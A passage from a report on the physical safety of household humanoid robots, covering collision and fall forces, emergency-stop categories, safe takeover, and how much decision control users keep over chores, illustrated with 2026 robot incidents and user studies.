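A toddler's head is about level with the robot's hands or thighs. ISO limits the force of slow contact with an adult skull to 130 N, which restricts a 30 kg robot to about 0.17 m/s. A toddler's head may tolerate less force. Under ISO's draft report, designers are to prevent all contact above the shoulders. This is a sensible rule for a home, though it is hard to follow around a toddler who is 80 cm tall.

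Better data on children will be difficult to get because ethics committees are unlikely to approve pendulum impact tests on them. Child-sized crash-test dummies might partly fill the gap. Until better data are available, the adult figures are best treated as upper bounds, and manufacturers should aim for the pain-free values wherever a child may be within the robot's reach.

### The kick in Urumqi

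In June 2026 a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach during a show in Xinjiang, China. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) identifies the robot as a Unitree G1 in a clown wig. The boy was not seriously hurt, but his mother complained that the staff were slow to react. Newsbeast's *Ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ κλώτσησε παιδί στο στομάχι κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης πολεμικών τεχνών* reports that the show was a martial-arts display in the Urumqi Botanical Garden. The robot staggered back after the kick, regained its balance and carried on with its routine.

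A limit on walking speed would not have protected the boy, because the leg was moving much faster than the body. The reports don't give the speed of the foot. If it moved at 3 m/s with an effective mass of 3 kg, the formula gives a force of about 500 N on an adult abdomen, more than twice the limit. The equivalent in a home is an arm swinging out to close a cupboard. The manufacturer has to check the speed of every part that can hit someone, including when the robot stays in one place.

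Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". If so, the kick was programmed, and the mistake was letting spectators stand within reach. A robot that cannot tell whether someone is in the way can injure them even when it is working correctly.

NDTV also describes a school sports day in Xinjiang a month earlier, where a robot tripped, fell and kept kicking at the performers around it. According to Mint, makers of humanoids say they know of no one seriously injured or killed by their robots. That is weak evidence of safety in homes, where hardly any of these robots have worked so far.

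### The energy of a fall

The most energy a falling robot can release is *mgh*, its mass times gravity times the height of its centre of mass. With the centre of mass at 0.9 metres, this is about 265 joules for a 30 kg robot and 706 joules for an 80 kg one. The earlier estimates for the two robots were slightly lower because a fallen robot's centre of mass is still several centimetres above the floor.

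The chest limit of 280 N corresponds to only 1.6 joules (*F*²/2*k*), the energy of a 1 kg bag of sugar dropped from 16 cm. The floor and the robot's joints absorb part of a fall's energy, and the robot may hit someone with only an arm while its body lands beside them. But less than 1% of the fall's energy is enough to exceed the limit. The limit is based on pain, so this comparison does not show how severe the injury would be. The calculation also treats the body as a simple spring, which is a poor model under such a load.

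The robot's weight matters far more in a fall than in a slow bump. In a bump, the person moves back, and the reduced mass of the collision, *μ*, can never exceed the person's own effective mass. An 80 kg robot hits an adult chest with only about 25% more force than a 30 kg robot at the same speed, and moving the heavier robot a little more slowly makes up the difference. In a fall, the energy rises in proportion to the weight, so the heavier robot releases 2.7 times as much, and its speed can't be limited in the same way. If a stiff robot 168 cm tall topples over, pivoting at its feet, its head comes down at roughly 7 m/s whatever its weight, and a toddler on the floor has no room to recoil.

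After the impact, the robot may still be lying on the person. A 30 kg robot exceeds the 140 N limit for steady pressure if about half its weight rests on the chest, and an 80 kg robot exceeds it with less than a fifth of its weight. The IEEE Humanoid Study Group warns that a machine of more than 60 kg could trap pets, toddlers or older people underneath. In the group's data, the average humanoid is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, so most current designs are closer in weight to the 80 kg robot than to NEO.

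### Design measures and their costs

Recent research on the physical safety of humanoids concentrates on avoiding collisions through better perception, on mechanisms that give way, and on control that copes with faults and falls, according to Sárosi. Most measures help with collisions or pinning but do little about a fall:

| Measure | Collision | Pinning | Fall | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
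| Soft cover | Lower peak force | Spreads the pressure | Little help | Bulk, cleaning, trapped heat |
| Low-force joints | Little help | Lower steady force | No help | The robot lifts less |
| Yielding control | Lower force in longer contacts | The person can push the arm away | No help | Less precise movement; relies on sensors and software |
| Lower speed near people | Lower force | Lower initial force | Little help | Slower chores |
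| Wheeled base | Can be worse if the base is heavy | Can be worse if the base is heavy | Prevents most falls | Stairs, thresholds, floor space |
| Controlled collapse | No help | No help | Smaller danger area | Needs working joints; does not protect anyone at the robot's feet |

Soft covers are still rare. The IEEE group found that all humanoids except those of 1X and Clone had shells of metal alloy, carbon fibre or hard plastic. A cover acts as a second spring, so one as stiff as the chest halves the combined stiffness and raises the permitted speed of a 30 kg robot from 0.43 to 0.60 m/s. The material must compress by 11 mm at 280 N without stiffening. Padding thick enough to protect against a fall would be impractical. Absorbing 265 joules with a constant force of 280 N takes about 95 cm, and even a tenth of that energy takes nearly 10 cm.

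Low-force joints make a robot less useful because they limit what it can lift. A hand that cannot press harder than 140 N, the limit for a trapped chest, cannot lift more than about 14 kg. A robot that can lift 70 kg, as 1X advertises for NEO, can in principle press with nearly 700 N, five times that limit. The designer could allow full strength only when the robot is holding a known load and nobody is close, but then a person's safety would again depend on the robot's sensors.

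Impedance control makes a robot arm's motors give way like a spring when something pushes against the arm. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi use it to lower the arm's effective mass, so that the arm is allowed to move faster under ISO/TS 15066. They simulated the method on a simple three-joint arm and a commercial arm, the Franka Emika Panda. In a home, a designer could instead keep the speed the same and use the lower mass to reduce the force of contact.

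But the software has very little time to react. In the spring model, the force of a 30 kg robot on an adult chest peaks about 40 milliseconds after first contact, and on a skull after about 8 milliseconds. A slower approach lowers the peak but does not delay it. Yielding control is therefore a more convincing safeguard against pinning than against a blow to the head.

Slowing the robot is the simplest way to reduce the force of a collision, since halving the speed halves the force in the model. But crossing a six-metre room takes about 4 seconds at NEO's walking speed and 35 seconds at 0.17 m/s. A robot that slows down only when somebody is near saves most of that time, but it has to detect everyone nearby, including a toddler behind a sofa.

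Brad Porter, founder of the robotics company Cobot, told Mint that the risks need to be kept in perspective. His wheeled robots move at walking speed and have no crushing grip. That is a reasonable approach to pinning, but under the formula, walking speed is too fast for any unpadded robot heavier than about 2 kg that collides with a person's chest.

A wheeled base makes a robot less likely to fall. Dexmate, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, puts the battery and electronics into the base of its robots. Its co-founder Yuzhe Qin told Mint that the robot "will not fall", but that claim is too strong for a home with children who climb. If the wheels reach 25 cm to either side and the centre of mass is 30 cm up, the robot tips over when tilted by about 40 degrees. If a heavy load on a raised arm lifts the centre of mass to 90 cm, about 16 degrees is enough. Still, such a robot normally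 stays upright when it loses power. It can't climb stairs, and the family needs to watch that the base doesn't roll over anyone's foot.

For a robot with legs, the remaining option is to make it fall less dangerously. The German company Neura Robotics builds a two-legged humanoid called 4NE1, which weighs 176 pounds (80 kg). Neura's founder, David Reger, told Mint that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot first tries to recover its balance and, if it cannot, collapses onto itself like an imploding building.

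If a robot of NEO's height sinks down within half a metre of its feet instead of toppling, the danger area shrinks from about 9 square metres to less than one. Its working joints can also slow the descent and absorb energy that would otherwise go into the floor or a person. But a toddler holding on to the robot's leg would still be inside the smaller area, and a push from a large dog may leave the robot no time to fold up.

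Reger's account is a company claim, and the article gives no test results. A buyer should ask Neura which faults it has tested and whether they include a complete loss of power. The buyer should also ask how far from the robot's feet any part of it landed, and how much force a child-sized dummy at its feet received.

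## Stopping the robot and taking over from it

A person who sees a robot going wrong must be able to stop it, and stopping it must not hurt anyone. These aims conflict on a two-legged robot, because the motors that could injure someone also keep the robot upright.

### Ways to stop a robot

People can stop a robot with a button, a voice command or an app, and its own safety system can trigger a protective stop.

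| Way to stop | What it depends on | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Button on the body | A free hand within reach of the robot | Anyone who can get close, including guests and older children; difficult with both hands on a walking frame |
| Wireless button | A radio link and a charged battery | Whoever carries it, including someone in bed or in a wheelchair |
| Voice command | Microphones, speech recognition, a fairly quiet room and sometimes a network | People whose speech the robot recognises, even with full hands; not toddlers or many people after a stroke |
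| App | A charged phone, a network and usually an account | One or two registered adults |
| Protective stop | Sensors that detect the danger and a working safety system | Needs no action, so it can also protect toddlers, sleeping people and pets |

An app is the weakest of these in an emergency. In early 2026, a humanoid that danced for customers at a Haidilao hot-pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, began hitting a table. Ngo (2026), in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao*, reports that one worker held the robot from behind while trying to open its control app. Two more joined in, and all three had to duck under its swinging hands. SFist's *Viral Video of Dancing Robot Going Nuts In Restaurant Was From Cupertino* (2026) reports that three people held the robot while a fourth repeatedly tried the app. The robot carried on for another minute, according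 to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*.

The robot was probably not faulty. The Daily Beast's *restaurant staff struggle to restrain dancing robot causing dining room chaos* quotes an employee as saying that someone had "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space". According to eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*, Haidilao told NBC News that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control" and that staff had moved it closer to the table at a guest's request. These explanations could both be true. The only damage was some spilled sauce, but the people in the room could not stop the robot promptly, even if it was following its program exactly.

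A wireless button is quicker, but its user can lose it. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) describes a video of this happening with a robot from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It's unclear from the brief report whether the engineer had another way to stop the robot. In a home, the button should hang from a wrist or neck strap and work from well outside the robot's reach. It should also send a signal several times a second, so that the robot stops if the signal disappears. The robot will then also stop if the button's battery runs out, which is annoying but safe if the robot can stop safely.

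Mala Bhargava, a columnist for Mint, asks for a physical switch that cuts power to movement without needing Wi-Fi, the cloud or an app. Such a switch suits a wheeled robot better than a two-legged one. It also has to stay within reach after a fall. The humanoid that collapsed at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026 lay on its back, which would have covered any button between its shoulders. A button on the chest and another on the back would avoid this.

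The cause of the Beijing incident is uncertain. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) says that the remote-control connection "reportedly" failed and that engineers appeared to struggle to power the robot down. RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу* (2026), the account closest to the scene, relays a Chinese news portal's report on a visitor's video. It confirms that staff at the stand tried and failed to calm the robot but mentions no lost connection. Neither article says where the robot's off switch was.

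### Why a watching person is too slow

Suppose someone is watching the robot with a stop button in hand, and takes one second to notice a danger and press the button. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels half a metre before braking begins. If it then slows by 1 m/s every second, it needs another 12.5 cm to stop. At NEO's walking speed of 1.4 m/s, the robot travels 1.4 metres before braking and about 1 metre while braking, or about 2.4 metres in all.

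A one-second reaction time is optimistic. Someone who has to find a phone, unlock it and open an app may need eight seconds, in which a robot moving at 0.5 m/s covers four metres. If a toddler is also running towards the robot at 1 m/s, the gap between them closes by 1.5 metres in one second.

An automatic system that reacts in a tenth of a second stops the slower robot within about 18 cm. The faster one still needs 1.1 metres, nearly all of it for braking. Quicker sensors would barely shorten that distance, and harder braking could topple a two-legged robot or spill what it carries. The faster robot therefore has to slow down before it reaches a doorway or a blind corner.

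Once the robot has hit someone, a stop button can't reduce the force of the blow, which peaks long before anyone can press the button. It can't stop a fall either, because cutting the power doesn't hold the robot up. A stiff robot of NEO's height that has tilted by 5 degrees reaches the floor about 1.2 seconds later.

Robots need automatic safeguards against collisions, swinging arms, excessive grip force and loss of balance. A person can deal with slower problems, such as a robot that picks up the wrong medicine bottle, heads for a room where a baby is sleeping or keeps wiping a table with a dirty cloth. If a robot pins a person, it must limit its force automatically, and someone must be able to free the trapped person.

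As a reasonable rule of thumb, a person should not be the only protection if harm can follow within about five seconds of the first visible sign of trouble. Five seconds gives someone time to look up, understand what is happening and reach a nearby button. If nobody is in the room, even slow hazards need automatic protection.

### The three stop categories

Pressing a stop button can have different effects. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises:

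- **Category 0:** the machine loses power immediately.
- **Category 1:** the machine comes to a controlled halt and then loses power.
- **Category 2:** the machine comes to a controlled halt and keeps its power.

Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* calls category 0 an "uncontrolled stop". Universal Robots' *Glossary* says the company's robot arm may leave its planned path during such a stop, because each joint brakes as fast as it can. Universal Robots uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety system has a fault. This is a good choice for an arm on a fixed base, since the arm can't fall over.

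On a two-legged robot, a category 0 stop ends the constant joint adjustments that keep it balanced. If brakes lock the joints, the robot can tip over while rigid, and if it has no brakes, its legs fold.

For a standing humanoid, the best choice is usually a category 1 stop, in which the robot sits or kneels before switching off its motors. But a controller designed for an industrial arm may cut the power too early. In ABB's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a category 1 stop removes power after about one second. A humanoid that lowers its centre of mass by half a metre at 25 cm/s needs two seconds, so it would lose power halfway down. Before cutting the power, its software should wait until sensors confirm that the body is resting on the floor, or until a longer time limit runs out.

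A category 2 stop leaves the humanoid standing but not completely still, because its ankles keep making corrections and it may have to take a step if someone bumps into it. Under the European version of the standard, as restated in a manual by the motor manufacturer JVL, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1 and must override all other functions. A "pause" button that leaves a humanoid standing under power therefore doesn't qualify as an emergency stop. Buyers should ask which category each button and voice command triggers.

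The right category also depends on the robot's posture. A robot that is thrashing on its back has already fallen, so cutting its power at once is usually safest. The safety system can select the category automatically if it measures the angle of the torso and checks whether the feet carry any weight.

The coming standard for actively balanced industrial robots may not settle these details. Novanta, a company in the ISO working group, writes in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the aim is to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them.

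### Keeping safety separate from the learned controller

Many new domestic robots choose their movements with a neural network trained on examples. Nobody can list every situation in which such a network will choose badly, so engineers put the safety functions, such as speed limits and protective stops, in a separate system with simple fixed rules. The rules might limit the robot to 0.17 m/s when a person is within a metre and stop it when the person is within 30 cm. This system has to detect the person, but its rules don't depend on whether the robot is folding towels or loading a dishwasher.

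ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions from performance level a to e by how often they may fail dangerously, meaning they would not work when needed. Level a allows up to one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours of operation, level d fewer than one per million hours, and level e fewer than one per 10 million.

A robot that works eight hours a day runs for about 2,900 hours a year. In a fleet of 10,000 such robots, a function that only just meets level d could fail 29 times a year, and one that only just meets level e about three times. Not every failure would injure someone, because the function may be repaired before anyone needs it.

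The standard's method for choosing the level uses factors like those in the risk assessment: how severe the injury could be, how often people are near the hazard, and their chance of avoiding it. If a toddler often plays near a robot heavy enough to cause permanent injury, all three factors get the worst rating, which leads to level e. At that level, the function needs two channels that monitor each other, so that one broken part can't disable it.

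The whole chain has to meet the required level, including the parts that carry out the stop. On a wheeled robot, the last part may be a switch that cuts the motor power. On a two-legged robot, it includes the leg motors, joint sensors, power supply and balance controller that the robot needs to sit down.

Suppose the sensor and safety logic together fail dangerously 0.3 times per million hours, which would be level d, while the sitting movement fails 5 times. The complete function then fails 5.3 times per million hours and reaches only level b. A certificate for the safety computer alone is therefore weak evidence that a humanoid can stop safely.

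The balance controller may also be learned, in which case the safety stop depends on the kind of software it is supposed to guard against. A manufacturer can reduce this dependence by adding a second, simpler controller that sits the robot down and runs on a computer that keeps working if the main one crashes. This controller is hard to add late in development. Carole Franklin of the trade association A3 told ZDNet Korea that humanoid companies should plan their safety architecture and certification from the start of development.

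A completely separate safety system knows little about the situation, so it will stop the robot more often than necessary. Nvidia's new safety system for humanoids is meant to let a robot keep working when conditions are safe. Amit Goel, a senior director at the company, told Mint that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often. That could make a robot more useful in a busy kitchen, but if the two share a chip or software, one fault can disable both. The manufacturer should show that the protective stop still works after the main computer has crashed.

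### When stopping causes harm

A safe state is a condition in which the robot can remain without hurting anyone until a person deals with it. It depends on what the robot is doing:

| Situation | Danger of an immediate power cut | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Standing on a clear floor | The robot falls | Sitting or kneeling, then power off |
| Lying on the floor, limbs moving | Usually little | Power off at once |
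| Holding a hot pan | The pan drops or tips | Standing still with the pan level; then pan on a heatproof surface, robot seated and power off |
| Supporting a person | Both fall | Steady support until the person is sitting or has another hold |
| Gripping or hugging a person | Brakes may lock the arms around them | Arms yielding and hands open, with the robot still balanced |
| Standing on stairs | The robot falls down the stairs | Both feet on a step and a hand on the rail; then a slow move to the nearest landing |

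A robot that collapses also drops what it is carrying. Yangcheng Evening News' *高通机器人演示时突然“瘫倒”，被盖上黑布抬走* (2026) reports that a Qualcomm robot's knees buckled during a demonstration in July 2026 and its tray fell. Qualcomm had not given a technical explanation. If the tray had held a pan of boiling water, the water could have scalded someone even if the robot's body had stayed close to its feet as it collapsed.

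Even a controlled halt can spill a hot liquid. In a pan 24 cm wide, braking at 1 m/s² raises the water at the front rim by about 1.2 cm, and braking at 3 m/s² raises it by 3.7 cm. Sloshing can raise it further. A robot that carries hot liquids would have to move slowly enough to stop gently, which is another reason to ban the task, at least at first.

If a toddler runs up while the robot is holding the pan, continuing to the worktop may be as dangerous as dropping the pan. The robot should stand still and keep the pan level until an adult has moved the child or taken the pan.

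Stopping is also difficult when the robot is holding someone. *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns* (Ticong, 2026) describes a performance at Xi'an Eurasia University in which a humanoid pulled a student into an unexpected hug and staff had to pull the robot away. A halt that froze the arms in place would have kept the student trapped. The arms should instead give way under light pressure, and the hands should have a mechanical release that works when the power is off.

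But the same release would be dangerous if the robot were helping a grandparent out of a chair. The safety system must detect whether the robot is trapping the person or supporting them. Force sensors may not be enough to distinguish the two, because a frightened person and an unsteady one can both push against the arm. Manufacturers should not let a robot bear anyone's weight until they can show that it tells these cases apart and keeps supporting the person after a fault.

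On stairs, the robot may have no safe way to sit down. Falling down a 2.5-metre storey would add about 735 joules for a 30 kg robot, nearly three times the energy of a fall on a level floor. Reserve power can help the robot reach the landing only if its legs still work, so nobody should be on the staircase while the robot is using it.

### Taking over and handing back

Someone who takes over may guide the robot's arm by hand, steer it with a controller or take the object the robot is holding. The main danger is a sudden jump when control changes. Suppose a handheld controller points to a spot 20 cm from the robot's hand. If the robot closes that gap in a tenth of a second, its hand moves at 2 m/s. If the arm acts like a spring with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, the same gap produces a force of 100 N on anything in the way.

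A smooth takeover has four steps:

1. The robot stops walking, keeps its balance and holds any load steady.
2. The software sets the new target to the hand's actual position, so nothing moves at the moment of the change.
3. A light or a spoken message shows who has control, and the software ignores movement commands from anyone else. Stop commands still work for everyone.
4. The person squeezes a switch or takes hold of the arm, and the robot follows slowly at first. At 10 cm/s, correcting the 20 cm gap takes two seconds.

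Taking an object from the robot needs similar care. An arm holding a 2 kg pan pushes upwards with about 20 N. If the person lifts the pan and the arm keeps pushing, the hand jerks upwards. The robot should reduce its push as the person takes the weight, and open its fingers only when the person is carrying nearly all of it.

Handing control back to the robot is risky because the scene may have changed. The person may have moved a pan, opened a drawer or let the dog in. When the person lets go, the robot should stay where it is instead of returning to its earlier position. It must discard any movements planned before the takeover and scan the area again. It can then announce its next action and start slowly once someone nearby confirms it.

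After an emergency stop, releasing the button must not restart the robot. Restarting should take a separate, deliberate action after the button is released. Anyone may stop the robot, but an adult should restart it, after checking the floor around and behind it.

A toddler who likes pressing the robot's red stop button may cause several false stops a day. If each one takes two minutes to clear, an irritated parent may eventually tape over the button. The manufacturer should make restarting quick but keep the button exposed, because a guest may need it.

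## Choosing how much control to keep over each task

A stop button lets people prevent harm, but the household also has to settle who makes everyday decisions, such as which jar the robot opens, when it may enter the bedroom and whether it throws away an old newspaper. One answer is that the robot should assist while each person keeps the decisions that matter to them. People can let the robot choose its route and grip, provided that they choose what happens to their food, belongings and bodies.

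### The case for the driving seat, and against it

Safety is one reason to keep people in charge, because the user often knows something that the robot doesn't, such as that a child is allergic to nuts. Another is self-determination, which matters even when the robot would have chosen well. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) describes a psychological theory that counts autonomy among the basic human needs and defines it as endorsing one's own actions. Keeping control may also be good for people's well-being. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites research that links a greater sense of control in older adults to better physical and psychological health, although good health may also give people more control over their lives.

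Critics object that constant control is tiring, that some people cannot exercise it, and that a capable robot may make fewer mistakes than the person directing it.

The objection about fatigue holds when the owner has to approve each movement. If a robot clears 20 objects from a table and its owner takes five seconds to approve each one, the owner spends 100 seconds supervising and might as well have cleared the table without the robot. But a single instruction for the whole task, such as "clear the table, and leave the newspaper", takes only a moment to give.

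A better interface can let many people who cannot hold a controller direct a robot. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes a robot system for daily tasks that reads the user's eye movements and brain signals and offers three levels of control. At the lowest level of automation, the user steers the robot by eye and commands each action. At the highest, the user picks a food or drink and the robot does the rest, so someone who cannot move their arms could still decide what to drink. But a toddler or a person with advanced dementia may be unable to make that decision, and then someone else has to make it.

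Some evidence supports the objection about mistakes. According to Yang and colleagues, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, found that giving the robot more autonomy improved performance in a grasping task but weakened the user's feeling of control. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Language Environment*, ran 13 virtual reality sessions in which one participant played a person, three played robots, and all four tidied a flat. In five sessions the robots led more than two-thirds of the conversations about who should do what, and all five groups finished the job. In the three sessions the person led, two groups stopped with 88% and 79% of the work done.

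This is weak evidence for letting robots lead. People played the robots, so the robots had human judgement. Their displays had a to-do list and object labels, which the person's display lacked. The person also led 54 of the 123 conversations, more than any single robot. Most participants said they preferred to be in charge, and one explained that the details didn't matter much "as long as I make the final decision".

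People react too slowly to prevent most collisions, so giving them control makes a home safer only when they have time to decide and have more information than the robot. Keeping people in control is much easier to defend for a robot's goals than for its movements.

### Four robots and six household tasks

Yang and colleagues surveyed 21 people about how much control they would want over a robot at home. Participants watched a 90-second video of Stretch, the light wheeled robot with one arm, and then read descriptions of four versions of it:

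- The fully autonomous robot takes commands and can also start chores that nobody asked for.
- The user-taught robot learns chores from the user's demonstrations and then does them alone. A dissatisfied user can take over with a controller.
- A professional drives the third robot remotely. The user can schedule chores, but the professional can log in whenever the robot is on.
- The user drives the fourth robot, from anywhere.

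For each version, participants rated six statements about control, intention, predictability, free will, decision-making and responsibility on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating measures their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling an action and its consequences.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which the robot that the user drives scores 3.365 points. The score drops by 0.865 if the robot acts autonomously and by 1.996 if a third party programs or drives it. If both apply, the model adds back 0.980 because the two losses overlap.

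| Robot | Calculation | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|---|
| Driven by the user | 3.365 | 3.37 |
| Taught by the user | 3.365 − 0.865 | 2.50 |
| Fully autonomous, programmed by the manufacturer | 3.365 − 0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980 | 1.48 |
| Driven by a professional | 3.365 − 1.996 | 1.37 |

Without the added 0.980, the fully autonomous robot would score 0.50, which is below the lowest possible rating. When users are not in control themselves, it makes almost no difference to them whether the robot acts alone or a stranger drives it.

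Yang and colleagues conclude that third-party involvement harms the user's sense of agency more than autonomy does. This is clearest for robots that a person drives, where having a professional at the controls instead of the user lowers the score by two points. Among autonomous robots, the one programmed by the manufacturer scores only about one point lower than the one taught by the user (1.48 against 2.50), which is not much more than the 0.87-point drop from autonomy alone. If the user trusts the third party, the model adds 1.25 points, which raises the professionally driven robot to 2.62, slightly above the user-taught one.

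The paper's summary says that the user-taught robot "highly preserved" the sense of agency. Its score of 2.5 is much better than 1.5, but it is still below the scale's midpoint of 3, so "highly" is too strong. It is also unclear why the user-taught robot did better. Unlike the fully autonomous robot, it was described as having a controller for taking over, and only the fully autonomous robot could start chores unasked. Participants may have valued the override or disliked the unrequested chores as much as they valued the teaching.

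In the second part of the survey, participants ranked the four robots for eight household scenarios. The researchers dropped two scenarios that had confused people. In the other six, participants wanted more involvement as the risk rose, and they wanted to be more involved when a robot was helping them than when a person was.

The low-risk tasks were watering plants and fetching the mail while the owner is away. Over 90% of the participants who stressed the low risk ranked one of the two autonomous robots first. More than a third of all participants had security or trust concerns, such as a stranger reading the address on a parcel.

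In the next two scenarios, the robot fed the dog or played a board game with the user's ill mother. Participants most often wanted to drive the robot themselves. They disagreed about the second choice, and 43% preferred the user-taught robot to the professional. Some wanted a human to control the robot for social reasons, and one compared the professional to a pet sitter. About a fifth said they distrusted third parties, and all of them ranked the user-taught robot above the professional.

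The riskiest scenarios were making a snack for a child with allergies and fetching medicine for a user recovering from surgery. In both, participants overwhelmingly chose to drive the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous one last. The survey had told them that a switch on the robot was the only way to turn it off, so a parent at work could not have stopped it remotely. Some participants may have chosen direct control mainly because they wanted a way to stop the robot.

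The study had only 21 participants, all aged 18 to 34 and recruited at an American university, and 18 of them were women. Nobody used a robot, so participants who imagined driving one from the office didn't experience the delay or the fatigue, though several worried that they would drive it badly. The results are a good guide to what young, educated people expect to want, but they are weak evidence about what keeps a child with an allergy safe.

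### People who need the help

People with disabilities have used real robots in several studies, most of them about eating. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), eight people with motor impairments tested a robot that scoops, wipes the spoon and feeds when the user presses the matching button. One man also used it at home. He moved a cursor with a head tracker, clicked with a one-button mouse, and completed more than 130 feedings. He decided when to take each bite, and the robot controlled its own movements.

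Users with limited arm and hand mobility gave a similar answer in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024), where they rated how much automation they wanted on a scale from 0 to 10. The most common answer was 5, and nobody chose the highest levels. They wanted to stay independent of technical devices but agreed that some automation would be useful or even essential.

Full autonomy sometimes does badly in comparisons of control methods because of how researchers define it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) compared four ways of controlling a feeding robot, from direct driving to full autonomy. The fully autonomous version pursued a goal without taking the user's into account. A person who wants the strawberry but gets the melon has lost control over the goal, no matter how smoothly the arm moves.

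A robot can also respond to a person who gives no commands. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) analysed comments from tests of two feeding robots that do this. One uses glasses that sense head movement, chewing and speech, and waits until the user seems ready for the next bite. The other watches the user's face, head and gaze for signs of discomfort and adjusts its speed and its distance from the mouth.

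All participants who commented on effort said that these robots reduced it. Of the 15 relevant comments about responsiveness in each study, 11 for the first robot and 13 for the second described a feeling of control. But only two of the 43 participants had motor impairments, and some of the researchers had helped to build the robots. One participant noticed that the glasses sometimes failed to detect chewing, and when that happens a user has to watch the spoon closely again. Users can also feel in control when they are not. If the sensors misread a grimace, a user who cannot turn away needs a command that always works.

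Older adults have asked for more explicit control over robotic furniture. For *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) interviewed four people in their seventies and eighties about a cabinet with motorised drawers and a cart that brings things. After watching videos of both, participants often wanted the system to ask before closing a drawer or moving the cart. One asked for adjustable drawer speeds to avoid being startled, and another wanted the cart to announce its route.

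All four, however, welcomed a cart that came unprompted when both their hands were full. A person carrying two bags of shopping cannot press a button, and the help is easy to refuse. One participant wanted the same cart to come only on request when it was offering a seat. The participants' answers depended on the situation, so a single autonomy setting for the whole robot would not have suited them, though four people who watched videos cannot represent older adults in general.

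### Does more autonomy mean less control?

Researchers have usually described autonomy as a single scale. Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014) proposed one with ten levels, from remote control to full autonomy, based on how far a robot senses, plans and acts for itself. They suggested that designers consider the complexity and risk of a task before choosing a level. Sensing, planning and acting also make a useful checklist for a chore such as watering plants, where a person or the robot could notice that the plants are dry, decide how much water they get, and pour it.

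Kim and colleagues criticise such scales for assuming that 90% human involvement leaves 10% for the robot. They reviewed 500 papers and found that 178 of the 235 that defined autonomy, or implied a definition, meant the absence of a human operator. Their own framework distinguishes six forms:

- Operational autonomy: how little a human operator is involved while the robot runs.
- Intentional autonomy: how far the robot works towards a goal that it represents internally.
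- Shared autonomy: how far the person and the robot are both purposefully involved.
- Non-deterministic autonomy: how much of the robot's behaviour nobody specified in advance.
- Cognitive autonomy: how far the robot reasons and makes decisions.
- Physical autonomy: how freely it moves, and how long it lasts without recharging.

Because the framework measures human and robot involvement separately, both can be high, as when an operator directs a swarm of drones that also pursue their own goals, or low, as with a robot that wanders aimlessly. More robot autonomy therefore does not have to mean less human control. For example, a user who teaches a robot to fold shirts in a particular way does much of the controlling beforehand, and the robot can then work alone.

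The survey by Yang and colleagues supports this only in part. A robot taught by the user scored about one point higher than one running the manufacturer's program, but still 0.87 below one the user drives. Good design can reduce the trade-off over a whole task, but at the moment when the hand closes on a jar, giving the robot more control usually leaves the person with less.

### A procedure for each task

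The household can choose the degree of control task by task, with help from the manufacturer's risk assessment:

1. Split the task into its decisions. Fetching medicine includes choosing the bottle, choosing the time and handing the bottle over.
2. Rate the severity of the worst plausible mistake as minor, serious or grave.
3. Work out how long the mistake stays reversible. A wrong bottle does no harm until somebody swallows the pills.
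4. List who will be present, including anyone who cannot read a label, get out of the way or call for help.
5. Ask how well the user can judge the result with the information they will actually have, which may be only a picture on a phone.
6. Choose one of the four arrangements below for each decision.

| Arrangement | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Direct control | The way of doing it matters, or the person wants to take part, and they can see enough and drive well |
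| Approval before acting | A mistake would be serious or hard to undo, and the person can judge the proposal |
| Report afterwards | A mistake would be minor or reversible, but the user might not notice it in time |
| No report | A mistake would be minor, reversible and obvious |

If a mistake could be serious and nobody can judge the proposal, none of the four is good enough. The household should change the task or do it without the robot.

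A robot should treat a task as approved only when somebody has said yes. *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* distinguishes a robot that waits for agreement from one that announces an action and goes ahead unless the user objects. Waiting requires more communication, but going ahead risks taking decisions away from the user. Silence is poor evidence of agreement when the user is asleep, hard of hearing or unable to speak after a stroke, so the second method suits only tasks for which a report afterwards would also be acceptable.

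People may also want to keep doing a harmless task themselves. A grandparent who enjoys watering the plants shouldn't have to show that the task is too risky for a robot.

### Plants, a snack and medicine

| Task | Severity | Reversible? | Who is present | Can the user judge the result? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watering plants, owner away | Minor | Mostly, within days | Nobody | Partly, from a photo | Report afterwards |
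| Snack for a child with an allergy, parent at work | Grave | Hardly, once the child has eaten | The child | Not for traces of an allergen | Approval for a sealed box; no preparation by the robot |
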